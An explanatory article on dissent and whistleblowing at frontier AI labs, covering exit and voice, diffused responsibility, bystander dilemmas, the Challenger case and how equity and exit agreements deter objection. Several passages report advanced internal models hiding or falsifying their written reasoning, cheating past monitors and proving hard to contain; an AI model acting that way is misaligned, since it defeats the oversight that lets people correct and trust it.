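# Internal dissent and whistleblowing at frontier AI labs

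## What are internal dissent and whistleblowing at an AI lab?

Internal dissent is disagreement with an employer's decisions that an employee expresses inside the organisation, openly or in confidence. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger, by a current or former member of an organisation, to someone able to act on it. Both became public issues in 2024 at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In May of that year, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. A few weeks later, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*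 (2024), an open letter asking the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without punishment. Worry about these risks has since grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely.

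Some of the people who object work on safety. Most people at a lab have other jobs, and it is less clear how they will act.

Suppose an engineer works on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The next run will be much bigger than the last, and the engineer has come to think that the company is scaling the model up before anyone there can reliably notice when it cheats, hides what it is doing or gets out of a test environment. Another team is responsible for this monitoring, and as far as the engineer knows, that team hasn't objected.

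The worry is plausible. Researchers have relied on having models write out their reasoning step by step so that a monitor can check it for signs of trouble. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or replaced it with a false account. A delay would also have a precedent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had held up pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security.

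### The engineer's options

The easiest step is to ask a colleague whether the worry makes sense. The engineer can then object to a manager, though the manager has a training run to deliver. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* advises people who run such teams to keep results as the main driver of decisions. If the manager dismisses the concern, the engineer can escalate by taking it to someone with more authority or independence, such as the head of research or a board member. Some labs also have an anonymous reporting line. Outside the company, the engineer can go to regulators or the press. The engineer can also resign, with or without telling anyone why.

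People tend to go through these options in roughly that order. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel and fail before they approach the media or legislators. A reporter doesn't meet the people who got an answer or gave up before that point. But Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* describes a similar pattern in workplaces generally, where the great majority of people who report tell someone inside the organisation, and external reports tend to follow when the organisation punishes or discourages internal ones.

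Most researchers use the definition of whistleblowing that the management scholars Near and Miceli gave in their 1985 paper *Organizational Dissidence*: "disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that their employers control, to people or organisations that may be able to do something about it. The discloser must also lack the authority to stop the practice, which excludes a chief executive but not an engineer.

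When Near and Miceli wrote, scholars disagreed about who has to hear a complaint for it to count as whistleblowing. Some counted only disclosures outside the organisation, while others counted any complaint that went beyond the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included both internal and external reports. They also doubted that a report up the normal chain of command is entirely different from whistleblowing, since managers learn from it that somebody knows about the practice and intends to stop it.

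A second way to sort the options comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1970 about what people do when a firm or organisation they belong to gets worse. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. Loyalty, or attachment, makes people slower to leave and so gives them more reason to try voice.

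| Option | In Hirschman's terms | Whistleblowing, on Near and Miceli's definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask a colleague | Weak voice | No, if the colleague has no power to act |
| Object to a manager | Voice | Disputed |
| Escalate | Voice | Yes, if the practice is illegal, immoral or illegitimate |
| Use an anonymous line | Voice | Yes, on the same condition |
| Go to a regulator | Voice, outside the company | Yes, on the same condition |
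| Go to the press | Voice, outside the company | Yes, on the same condition |
| Resign | Exit | Only if the employee also discloses something |

Employees can combine exit and voice. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X, accusing AI developers of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. According to KSL's *Gambling with our lives*, a CNN report, the thread drew wide attention after Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee who used voice without exit, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at under 10% over the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping control of a superintelligence.

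The threat of exit can also give voice its force. A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* points to the lab employees who threatened to leave en masse after their board fired the chief executive, and who got the chief executive back. (The company was OpenAI, in November 2023.)

### Who does what, and who sees what

The engineer's position depends a good deal on how a lab divides its work. Pre-training teams prepare the data and run the biggest computations. Post-training teams train the resulting model further, using worked examples and rewards for good answers, until it is useful as an assistant or an agent. Infrastructure engineers keep clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running. Safety staff are the employees assigned to assess or reduce the models' risks. They test for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Policy staff deal with governments.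 Product teams turn the model into products, and sales teams find customers.

Job advertisements give some idea of the labs' commercial work. When Epoch AI reviewed the labs' open positions, Anthropic had five product and engineering roles for improving its coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI had ten for its competing tool, Codex. xAI was hiring people in London and Dubai to sell to governments. Google DeepMind's advertisements revealed little about sales, because Google's existing sales organisation sells the Gemini models.

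Staff outside the safety teams are not specialists in questions of danger, however expert they are in their own work. But the boundaries between roles are less clear than an organisation chart suggests. The newsletter Engineering Leadership reports that software engineers at OpenAI often work directly on models, including post-training them, and that researchers and engineers are sometimes on the same team. Job titles don't help outsiders much either, since "member of technical staff" can cover almost any of these roles.

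Near and Miceli distinguish employees whose jobs officially require them to report wrongdoing, such as internal auditors and ombudsmen, from those whose jobs do not. Colleagues may still unofficially pressure the first group to keep quiet. The distinction fits AI labs well, since safety staff are in something like the first group. Nobody has asked a pre-training engineer for an opinion on monitoring, so the engineer has to raise any concerns about it on their own initiative.

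The engineer does learn about a lab's systems early. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* states that labs hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how likely different kinds of harm are. Employees may use a model for months before the public hears of it, and they know the deadlines. Mills's sources described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and internal tests in which those models proved difficult or impossible to contain. Some of the danger may arise before release, because a company can first use a model for its own work. During that period, only insiders and the people they choose to tell can object.

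Each insider has only some of the information, however. The pre-training engineer knows the size of the run and its start date, but may not know how often the monitoring tools miss something. The colleague who built those tools may know the miss rate but not the start date.

### A broken rule or a bad direction

Suppose the lab has published a safety framework, its own rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. In it, the lab promises to pass a certain monitoring test before any run above a certain size. If managers skip the test, the engineer can report a broken rule, and whoever receives the report can check the evidence, which is a document and a date. Without the promise, the run would be just as dangerous, but the engineer would be objecting to the lab's trajectory, meaning its speed and direction, and might not be able to name a rule that anyone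 had broken.

Near and Miceli would hesitate to call this whistleblowing. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they consider an organisation's acts legitimate when its members and society accept that it has the authority to do them. People who report acts outside that authority are whistleblowers, while those who suggest improvements to acts they merely dislike may be engaged in "some other form of dissidence". How big a model to train looks like an ordinary management decision, so the engineer would count as a dissident.

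The line can move, though. Near and Miceli give the example of some firms that once required employees to buy the firm's products, a practice that lost its legitimacy because employees stopped accepting it. Their definition also covers "immoral" practices as well as "illegal" ones. An engineer who thinks that no company has the authority to take this risk with other people's lives can fairly claim to be a whistleblower, but colleagues who see the disagreement as a scheduling dispute will not accept that claim.

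*A Right to Warn* raised the same problem with the law, arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks its signers feared were not yet regulated. Legislators have since filled part of this gap, for example in California. But Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst interviewed by Transformer, doubted that even a law written around public health would clearly cover risks such as those from AI persuasion. A definition of whistleblowing for AI labs therefore needs to include danger as well as wrongdoing.

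*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, is a clear example of an objection to trajectory, since the signers accuse no company of breaking any rules. They warn that automated AI research may speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it. The signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It would be odd to call it dissent when employees sign the same statement as their chief executive, but an Anthropic engineer who cited the statement and asked Amodei to postpone the next training run would be dissenting.

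Managers have reasons to distinguish reports of broken rules from complaints about the organisation's direction. According to Near and Miceli, a whistleblower may bring an organisation information it badly needs, but the organisation may become ungovernable if it condones every challenge to managers' right to make decisions. Transformer notes that executives at AI companies also worry that staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

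For *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Those who had seen apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and if they had convincing evidence. The engineer's concern is very serious, but the evidence is a forecast that well-informed colleagues will dispute. Objections to a lab's trajectory will therefore probably be less common than reports of broken rules, even if employees worry about the trajectory more.

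### Five reasons for saying nothing

If the rest of the pre-training team says nothing, outsiders cannot tell why. The team members may have considered the problem and agreed with the company that the run should go ahead. They may not know about the problem because nobody has shown them the test results. They may defer to the safety team, expecting it to speak up if something were wrong. They may think that objecting is futile. Or they may fear retaliation, which is punishment for raising a concern and ranges from exclusion or lost projects to dismissal.

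In Near and Miceli's account of whistleblowing, an observer has to judge that something is wrong and then, separately, decide to report it. Agreement, ignorance and deference keep people from making that judgement, while those who have already made it stay quiet because they are afraid or think reporting would be futile.

A lab's critics can easily overlook staff who agree with their employer, and this agreement is harder to measure than it looks. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A person can therefore believe that the industry is moving dangerously fast and still think their own employer should carry on. A survey that asks staff whether they are worried would count that person as a silent dissenter. It would be better to ask whether the employer should delay its next training run even if no competitor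 did.

One way to detect fear is to compare what people say under their own names with what they say anonymously. All four signers of *A Right to Warn* who worked at OpenAI at the time withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left OpenAI gave theirs. This is consistent with fear of the employer, but the numbers are very small, and Neel Nanda signed by name while working at Google DeepMind.

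There is older and larger evidence on whether futility or fear does more to deter reporting. In a survey of US federal employees that the Merit Systems Protection Board published in 1981, about 80% of respondents named efficacy, meaning whether a report would achieve anything, as one of the two things that mattered most in deciding whether to report. About 40% named protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli also cite two studies in which people's willingness to complain again was closely related to whether they thought managers' attitudes had changed, and not to whether they had suffered retaliation. This may not carry over to AI labs. Transformer points out that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed. Fear may well count for more there than in the civil service. One way to find out would be to compare whether reports increase more after a firm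 guarantee against retaliation or after staff see managers act on a complaint.

If a lab circulated its monitoring results to the pre-training team and objections followed, ignorance would explain much of the team's earlier silence. If no one objected until a member of the safety staff spoke up, and several engineers then did the same, their earlier silence would look like deference.

Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on a frontier lab's whole workforce. Mills's reporting shows that some people who know these companies well are more worried than the companies' public conduct suggests, and that they prefer to tell a reporter so anonymously. It can't show how many such people there are, because satisfied employees have little reason to contact a journalist.

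The causes of silence also combine, so a lab's board can learn very little from an empty inbox on its anonymous reporting line. Anonymity removes some of the fear, but an engineer who expects no reply still won't bother to write, and one who has never seen the test results has nothing to report.

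## How does narrow specialisation keep staff quiet?

A pre-training engineer may worry about monitoring, but the company has assigned that job to someone else. Companies divide the work this way because nobody can master chip clusters, training data and tests for dangerous abilities all at once. Programmers have similarly divided large systems into modules since the 1970s, so that someone working on one part can ignore the details of the others. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that modularity is a way of thinking as well as a way of writing code. Engineers who learn to ignore other people's modules may also learn to ignore the people the finished system could harm.

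This division of labour makes engineers more likely to be unaware of the danger and to defer to the safety team. It can also keep them from feeling responsible, or make an objection seem out of place. An engineer can feel fully responsible without having the information, and even one who has all of it may feel that it isn't their place to object.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) adds that when many people contribute to a harm, each is less likely to notice their own share of responsibility, and others are less likely to hold them to it.

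In a training run, one team picks the data, another keeps the chips running, an executive approves the budget and the safety team tests the model. If the model later does serious damage, each of them can truthfully say that their work alone would have been harmless.

Thompson thinks people give up on individual responsibility too quickly. On the usual criteria, a person is responsible for an outcome if their actions or omissions helped cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Whether anyone meets these criteria depends a lot on how one describes the outcome. Nobody may count as the cause of an oil spill, but we may be able to find out who neglected the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, even if nobody counts as the cause of an AI disaster, several people may have known that the monitoring test was unfinished and helped start the run anyway. The pre-training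 engineer could be one of them, and having kept quiet would not excuse the engineer, because omissions count too.

Engineers themselves tend to define their responsibilities more narrowly. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it. One had no time in the working week for responsible AI and said nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A user experience researcher left an ethics assessment to the software engineers because "it was not my role", despite thinking someone who talked to customers might have filled it in better. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad to have programme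 managers as a buffer between the engineers and the users.

People whose tools had the widest range of uses were especially likely to consider them neutral. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. A pre-training engineer could say much the same, since other teams and outside customers decide what the model is for. But the comparison fails if the worry is that the model itself will get out of control. That could happen inside the lab before any customer uses it, so there may be nobody later in the process to blame.

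The interviewees could still recognise harm when they looked directly at it, even though their work was narrow. One engineer's team had taken on what the client called an object-tracking project. She watched the client's videos, which showed garment workers on shifts from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and realised that the software would record their breaks as idle time. Her team kept putting the project off until the client went away. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who inspected the footage.

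The paper came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, so its interviews predate present conditions at the labs. It dealt mainly with software that passes from one organisation to another. At a lab, the people who test for danger may work in the same building as the people who train the model, which makes it easier for one group to ask the other. The sample was also small and included only one woman. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and *No One to Blame* (2026) still cite the paper on how shared work dilutes responsibility. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviews the wider literature and lists modularity with three other common barriers: the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and organisational culture.

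### Concerns about the task and concerns about the company

Some engineers do feel responsible. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied what these engineers do about it. Between May and August 2022 they surveyed 115 people, who had been writing code for 17 years on average, and interviewed 21 of them. They sought out people with ethical concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. Like the interviews by Widder and Nafus, it also predates the labs' present size and wealth.

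The response to a concern depended heavily on how much of the employer's business it called into question. When one engineer reported a problem with simulations of construction crane safety, the company carried out a big investigation and found a data entry error. On another job, the same engineer objected to a feature that would round off map coordinates and so wrongly deny some people flood insurance. He suggested adding a "maybe" answer for houses near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. An employee of a payday lender objected to the business model itself and saw no point in saying so: "It's not really a concern you can raise."

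A pre-training engineer who finds a bug in the training data is in the same position as the engineer with the crane simulations. An engineer who thinks the next training run is too big is much more like the payday lender's employee, because training bigger models is a large part of what a frontier lab is for.

Some engineers had more success when they presented an ethical concern as a practical one. A researcher who feared that a facial identification system would help with surveillance told managers that the team was too short-staffed to build it. The managers agreed to switch to an easier task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Other engineers asked for a different project, did deliberately poor work or resigned. These tactics let people avoid taking part in work they objected to, but the work often went on without them, and a manager who hears only about staffing doesn't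 learn about the ethical objection.

The engineers in one study thought dealing with harm was someone else's job, while those in the other lost sleep over it. This difference probably comes from how the studies recruited participants, but it still means that a stronger sense of responsibility would not be enough to make engineers effective objectors.

There is newer evidence that regret and compliance go together. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey by scholars in Oslo of 421 software developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a tool for surveilling citizens. The respondents were developers in general answering a hypothetical question, and their answers don't show how much of the compliance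 is about money.

### The feeling that a concern is out of place

Many employees stay quiet without ever working out whether an objection would succeed. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied people's taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that these beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company.

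*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blogger's summary of the paper, lists five of these beliefs. Employees assume that the boss identifies with whatever they want to criticise. They think they need solid data or a solution before they speak, and that they shouldn't bypass the boss or embarrass the boss. They also expect speaking up to have bad consequences for them. Accounting for these beliefs significantly improved the researchers' explanation of why people stayed silent.

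Applying the five beliefs to specialists takes a further inference, because none of them is about staying within one's role. The belief that only people with solid data may speak seems the most relevant. By that standard, the pre-training engineer couldn't question the monitoring, because only the monitoring team has the test results. Taking a complaint to another team can also look like going around one's own boss.

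Specialists may stay quiet because an issue seems outside their role, even when they don't feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's remark that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". An engineer told Widder and Nafus that answering questions about the wider product and business in his company's ethics assessment felt like overstepping his authority. People who feel this way usually don't check whether anyone would mind, so a lab can miss a warning even though no manager wanted to suppress it.

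### What each team cannot see

Even a confident employee can't report a danger they don't know about. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can hide a danger from its members without anyone concealing it. The website Psych Safety explains in its summary of the book that the division of labour splits up information, with barriers between work groups and between levels of the hierarchy.

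Suppose a lab's monitoring tool misses one in fifty attempts at cheating. The current model makes a hundred attempts a week, so two get through, and the monitoring team considers this tolerable. The infrastructure team is reserving enough chips to run the next model a hundred times as much. If the new model cheats at the same rate, two hundred attempts a week will get through. Neither team knows this figure, though neither has done anything wrong or hidden anything.

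Labs also deliberately withhold information from their own staff, and not only to keep critics uninformed. Rivals and foreign governments would like to know how the models work, and a lab that showed everything to every employee would be easier to steal from. As a result, fewer employees can work out what the lab as a whole is doing.

Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The forecast low for the night before the launch was 22°F, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that cold would affect the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping. They used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled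 them.

One of those managers was Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, who had at first supported the engineers. According to testimony before the presidential commission on the accident, a more senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then agreed to the launch. It was 36°F at liftoff, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

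That remark gave Lund no new information about the seals. But as an engineer he only had to judge whether they would hold, while as a manager he also had to think about an impatient customer. The decision also involved an especially damaging case of structural secrecy. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching in such cold.

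### Leaving it to somebody else

Even if the pre-training engineer has all the information, feels responsible and doesn't mind looking out of place, they still have a reason to wait, because somebody else might speak first. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

Suppose n people know about a danger. If at least one of them speaks up, everyone, including the speaker, gains a benefit b. Each person who speaks up suffers a loss c, which is smaller than b. They all decide at the same time without consulting one another.

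A person who speaks gets b − c, while a person who keeps quiet gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 people speaks and nothing otherwise. If each person keeps quiet with probability q, the others all keep quiet with probability q^(n−1), so silence is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

If speaking were clearly better than silence, everyone would speak, and then each person would do better to leave it to the rest. If silence were clearly better, nobody would speak, and then each person would do better to speak. So if everyone follows the same strategy, the two options must be worth the same:

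b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n people keep quiet is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the personal downside of speaking is a fifth of its benefit to each person, the results are as follows.

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | about 17% |
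| 100 | 1.6% | nearly 20% |

A person who knew that nobody else could speak up would always do so. Each added person makes everyone less likely to speak, by enough that the chance of total silence rises despite the larger number of possible speakers. Most of that rise comes from the first few people added, because the chance can never exceed c/b, the ratio of the cost of speaking to its benefit, which is 20% here. The cost matters more than the size of the group. If it were four-fifths of the benefit, ten people would all keep quiet 78% of the time.

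The model assumes that everyone knows about the danger, agrees on how bad it is and would lose the same amount by speaking up. It also assumes that nobody can talk to anybody else, that each person cares only about their own gains and losses, and that one objection is enough to change the decision. Real colleagues do talk, and many care about people outside the company, so in these respects the model underestimates how likely someone is to speak up. However, it overestimates what one objection can achieve. If an objection has only a small chance of changing the decision, b has to shrink accordingly, and once b falls below c, even the only person who knows about the danger will say nothing.

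The game also has solutions in which one particular person always speaks, everyone else always keeps quiet, and nobody has a reason to change. It is hard to choose that person without a discussion. A safety team solves this problem because the lab has announced in advance who will speak. But if the safety team stops speaking and other staff don't find out, those staff will continue to keep quiet.

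### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

Diekmann linked the game to an experiment with 72 New York University students, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings, and one of them began to stammer, choke and beg for help, as if having an epileptic seizure.

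Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds in the first group to 166 in the last. The students who did nothing were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands when the experimenter came in, and Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide whether to act.

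When asked afterwards, students in the larger groups said the presence of others had not affected them. Lab employees surveyed about why they kept quiet may similarly overlook the effect of having colleagues around.

The experiment also tested whether people would leave an emergency to an expert. Five students heard that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five went for help themselves, but that is too few people to support a conclusion. There seems to be no comparable test inside an AI lab.

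The experiment is less discouraging for the victim. Of the students who thought four others were listening, 62% reported the seizure within six minutes. If five real listeners had each acted independently at that rate, the chance of at least one report would have been 99%. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, points out that this result and later experiments contradict the game, in which larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. Guha proposes that some people prepare for the worst by acting as if nobody else will volunteer, and that a large group is likely to contain at least one of them.

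Half a century after the seizure experiment, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied surveillance footage of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%. A later article, *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, cites an earlier meta-analysis in which the bystander effect disappeared in dangerous emergencies and could even reverse.

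At the average street conflict, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders stepped in. That was usually enough, because a few people can break up a fight. Bystanders on the street can also see the fight and one another. Employees with private doubts about a training run are more like the students in their separate rooms, because they can't tell whether anyone else is worried.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, tested how many people want to be the one who helps. They gave all but one member of a group a $10 bonus, and those who received it could volunteer to give up a small sum so that the remaining member would get some money too. Only one volunteer had to pay. When helping was anonymous, 22% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment if it cost $1, and 15% if it cost $4. When the organisers promised to name the donor to the room, these figures rose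 to 36% and 19%. The share who refused to help even when nobody else could roughly doubled as the cost went up, to about 40%.

Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that such eager volunteers are enough to overcome the free-rider problem unless the task needs many people to take part. This fits AI labs fairly well, since a company with thousands of employees probably has someone who will raise a concern outside their own field, and some lab employees have done so. One such person may be enough to inform the leadership, but changing the size or date of a training run may take many, and anyone who speaks up stands to lose much more than $4.

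### When deference is reasonable

Leaving things to the safety team is often good judgement, though it has looked like a failing so far. Widder and Nafus interviewed a student who was building cancer-detection software without knowing how an X-ray machine produced the images. He couldn't tell what was wrong with the dataset, and Widder and Nafus doubted that better documentation would have helped, because he was badly placed to interpret it.

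The pre-training engineer could make a similar mistake about monitoring. A transcript in which a model lies to its users looks alarming, but it may come from a test the safety team designed to provoke lying, or a second safeguard may have caught the lie. The safety team can compare the transcript with thousands of others. False alarms also take up specialists' time. If one in a hundred employees at a company of 3,000 misreads something each month, the safety team has thirty mistaken warnings to answer, and a real one may have to wait.

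Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands gives engineers a reason to defer to a lab's safety team. When everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to act, so Thompson wants organisations to appoint particular people, with precisely defined duties, to watch for structural faults, and to hold those people accountable if they fail. A safety team comes reasonably close to this. But Thompson also wants the people responsible for decisions to have the independence and information to do their jobs, and an engineer can't assume that the safety team has either.

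The Challenger disaster shows the danger of assuming that a project wouldn't go ahead if the relevant specialists were worried. The seal engineers, who understood the risk best, objected to the launch and were overruled. Most of their colleagues had no way of knowing this, so someone elsewhere in the shuttle programme might have taken the decision to launch as a sign that the engineers had no concerns.

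Specialists can also get used to a danger. In Vaughan's account, which Psych Safety summarises, the shuttle's O-rings eroded more than their designers expected on flight after flight. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the people in charge reinterpreted the damage as something they understood and could tolerate. Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance. A monitoring team that sees a model cheat every week without serious consequences could likewise come to accept the cheating, while a newcomer from another team might still find it strange.

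The engineer can defer to the safety team's judgement without assuming that the team knows everything the engineer does. Even without the expertise to decide whether the monitoring is good enough for the next run, the engineer can tell the monitoring team how big that run will be and when it starts, or ask whether anyone on the team has already objected.

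## How do money, loyalty and office politics discourage objection?

An engineer risks very little by asking the monitoring team a question, but may lose a lot by continuing to press after a manager has said no. In Diekmann's game, how much a person lost by speaking up mattered more than how many people knew about the danger. At a frontier lab, much of that potential loss is in shares that the employee has not yet earned or cannot yet sell.

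### How equity ties people to a lab

Labs pay their staff partly in equity, which can mean shares, units that work like shares, or options to buy shares later at a fixed price. Employees earn this equity gradually, a process known as vesting. Suppose the pre-training engineer joins with a grant worth $8 million that vests evenly over four years. After one year, $2 million has vested, and if the lab dismisses the engineer that day, the engineer loses the other $6 million. If the lab's value has doubled by then, the engineer owns $4 million and stands to lose $12 million. The cost of dismissal therefore grows with the company's success, and a lab is usually worth most when its models are most capable.

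OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Fortune (2026). This pay totaled 46% of the company's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 other tech companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

Vested equity is safer, but staff at a private lab can't sell their shares on a stock exchange. Most have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or its investors offer to buy shares from staff at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares this way, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 36氪. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest averaged about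 $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for two years could sell.

In August 2026 OpenAI spent about $7 billion buying shares directly from current and former staff, 东方财富网's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026) reported. Anthropic also ran share sales for employees while it was private. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described one that would be open to "some employees".

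A former employee whom the company excludes from these sales may be unable to turn $2 million in vested shares into cash. Former employees who would otherwise be free to criticise a private lab can therefore still depend on its goodwill.

Money can also make people more independent. Someone who has already sold $8 million of shares can afford to resign. 36氪 notes that founders have traditionally tried to prevent big sales before a stock listing because staff who are already rich may not want to work so hard. If so, equity probably discourages objection most among people with a large grant who have been at the lab for only a year or two, while some of the richest employees may be the freest to object.

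Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. His shares would have started to vest after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon said he therefore had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he was giving up less than someone with no other savings would have been.

### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, the options and stock units it had granted staff came to $232.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts this at about $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees.

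The typical employee has much less than the average, because early staff hold a large part of the total. The average also ignores tax and includes unvested awards. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each and that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million. That would leave nearly half the staff below $10 million, though almost all of them would be millionaires. Exercising the options costs staff an average of $2.91 a share, which reduces the total by only about 2%.

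After a listing, the company has much less control over who can sell, so it would find it hard to stop a critic from selling. Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, but its terms are public and apply to whole classes of people. According to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) adds that former employees could also sell on the first day, and that holders can sell the remaining shares in stages over the next year.

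Employees still lose their unvested shares if they leave. But Anthropic's listing may make it easier for many people to leave, a possibility Palazzolo raised in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began. In early December, most staff shares were still locked up, so it was too soon to tell.

A listing also adds a new pressure, because everyone can see each day what the company is worth. The price closed at $88.30 on the second day of trading, down from $97.17, which cut the value of the average holding by about $4.7 million. If an employee's warning causes a fall like that, colleagues will know how much money it cost them.

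Until OpenAI goes public, its staff can sell their shares only when the company lets them. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but its timetable has slipped towards 2027, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Some people at the labs intend to give most of this money away. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. A pledge makes greed a less likely motive, but it doesn't remove the financial stake. An employee who hopes to give $10 million to malaria research has a generous reason to keep the job and want the share price to stay high.

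### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, OpenAI used its control over vested equity to keep former employees from criticising it. The blogger Zvi (2024) writes in *OpenAI* that the company gave departing staff a short deadline to sign a set of documents and threatened to confiscate their vested equity, or stop them from selling it, if they refused. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 17 May 2024 that the exit agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

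Many companies ask departing staff for this kind of promise, but they usually offer extra money in return. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that people had already earned.

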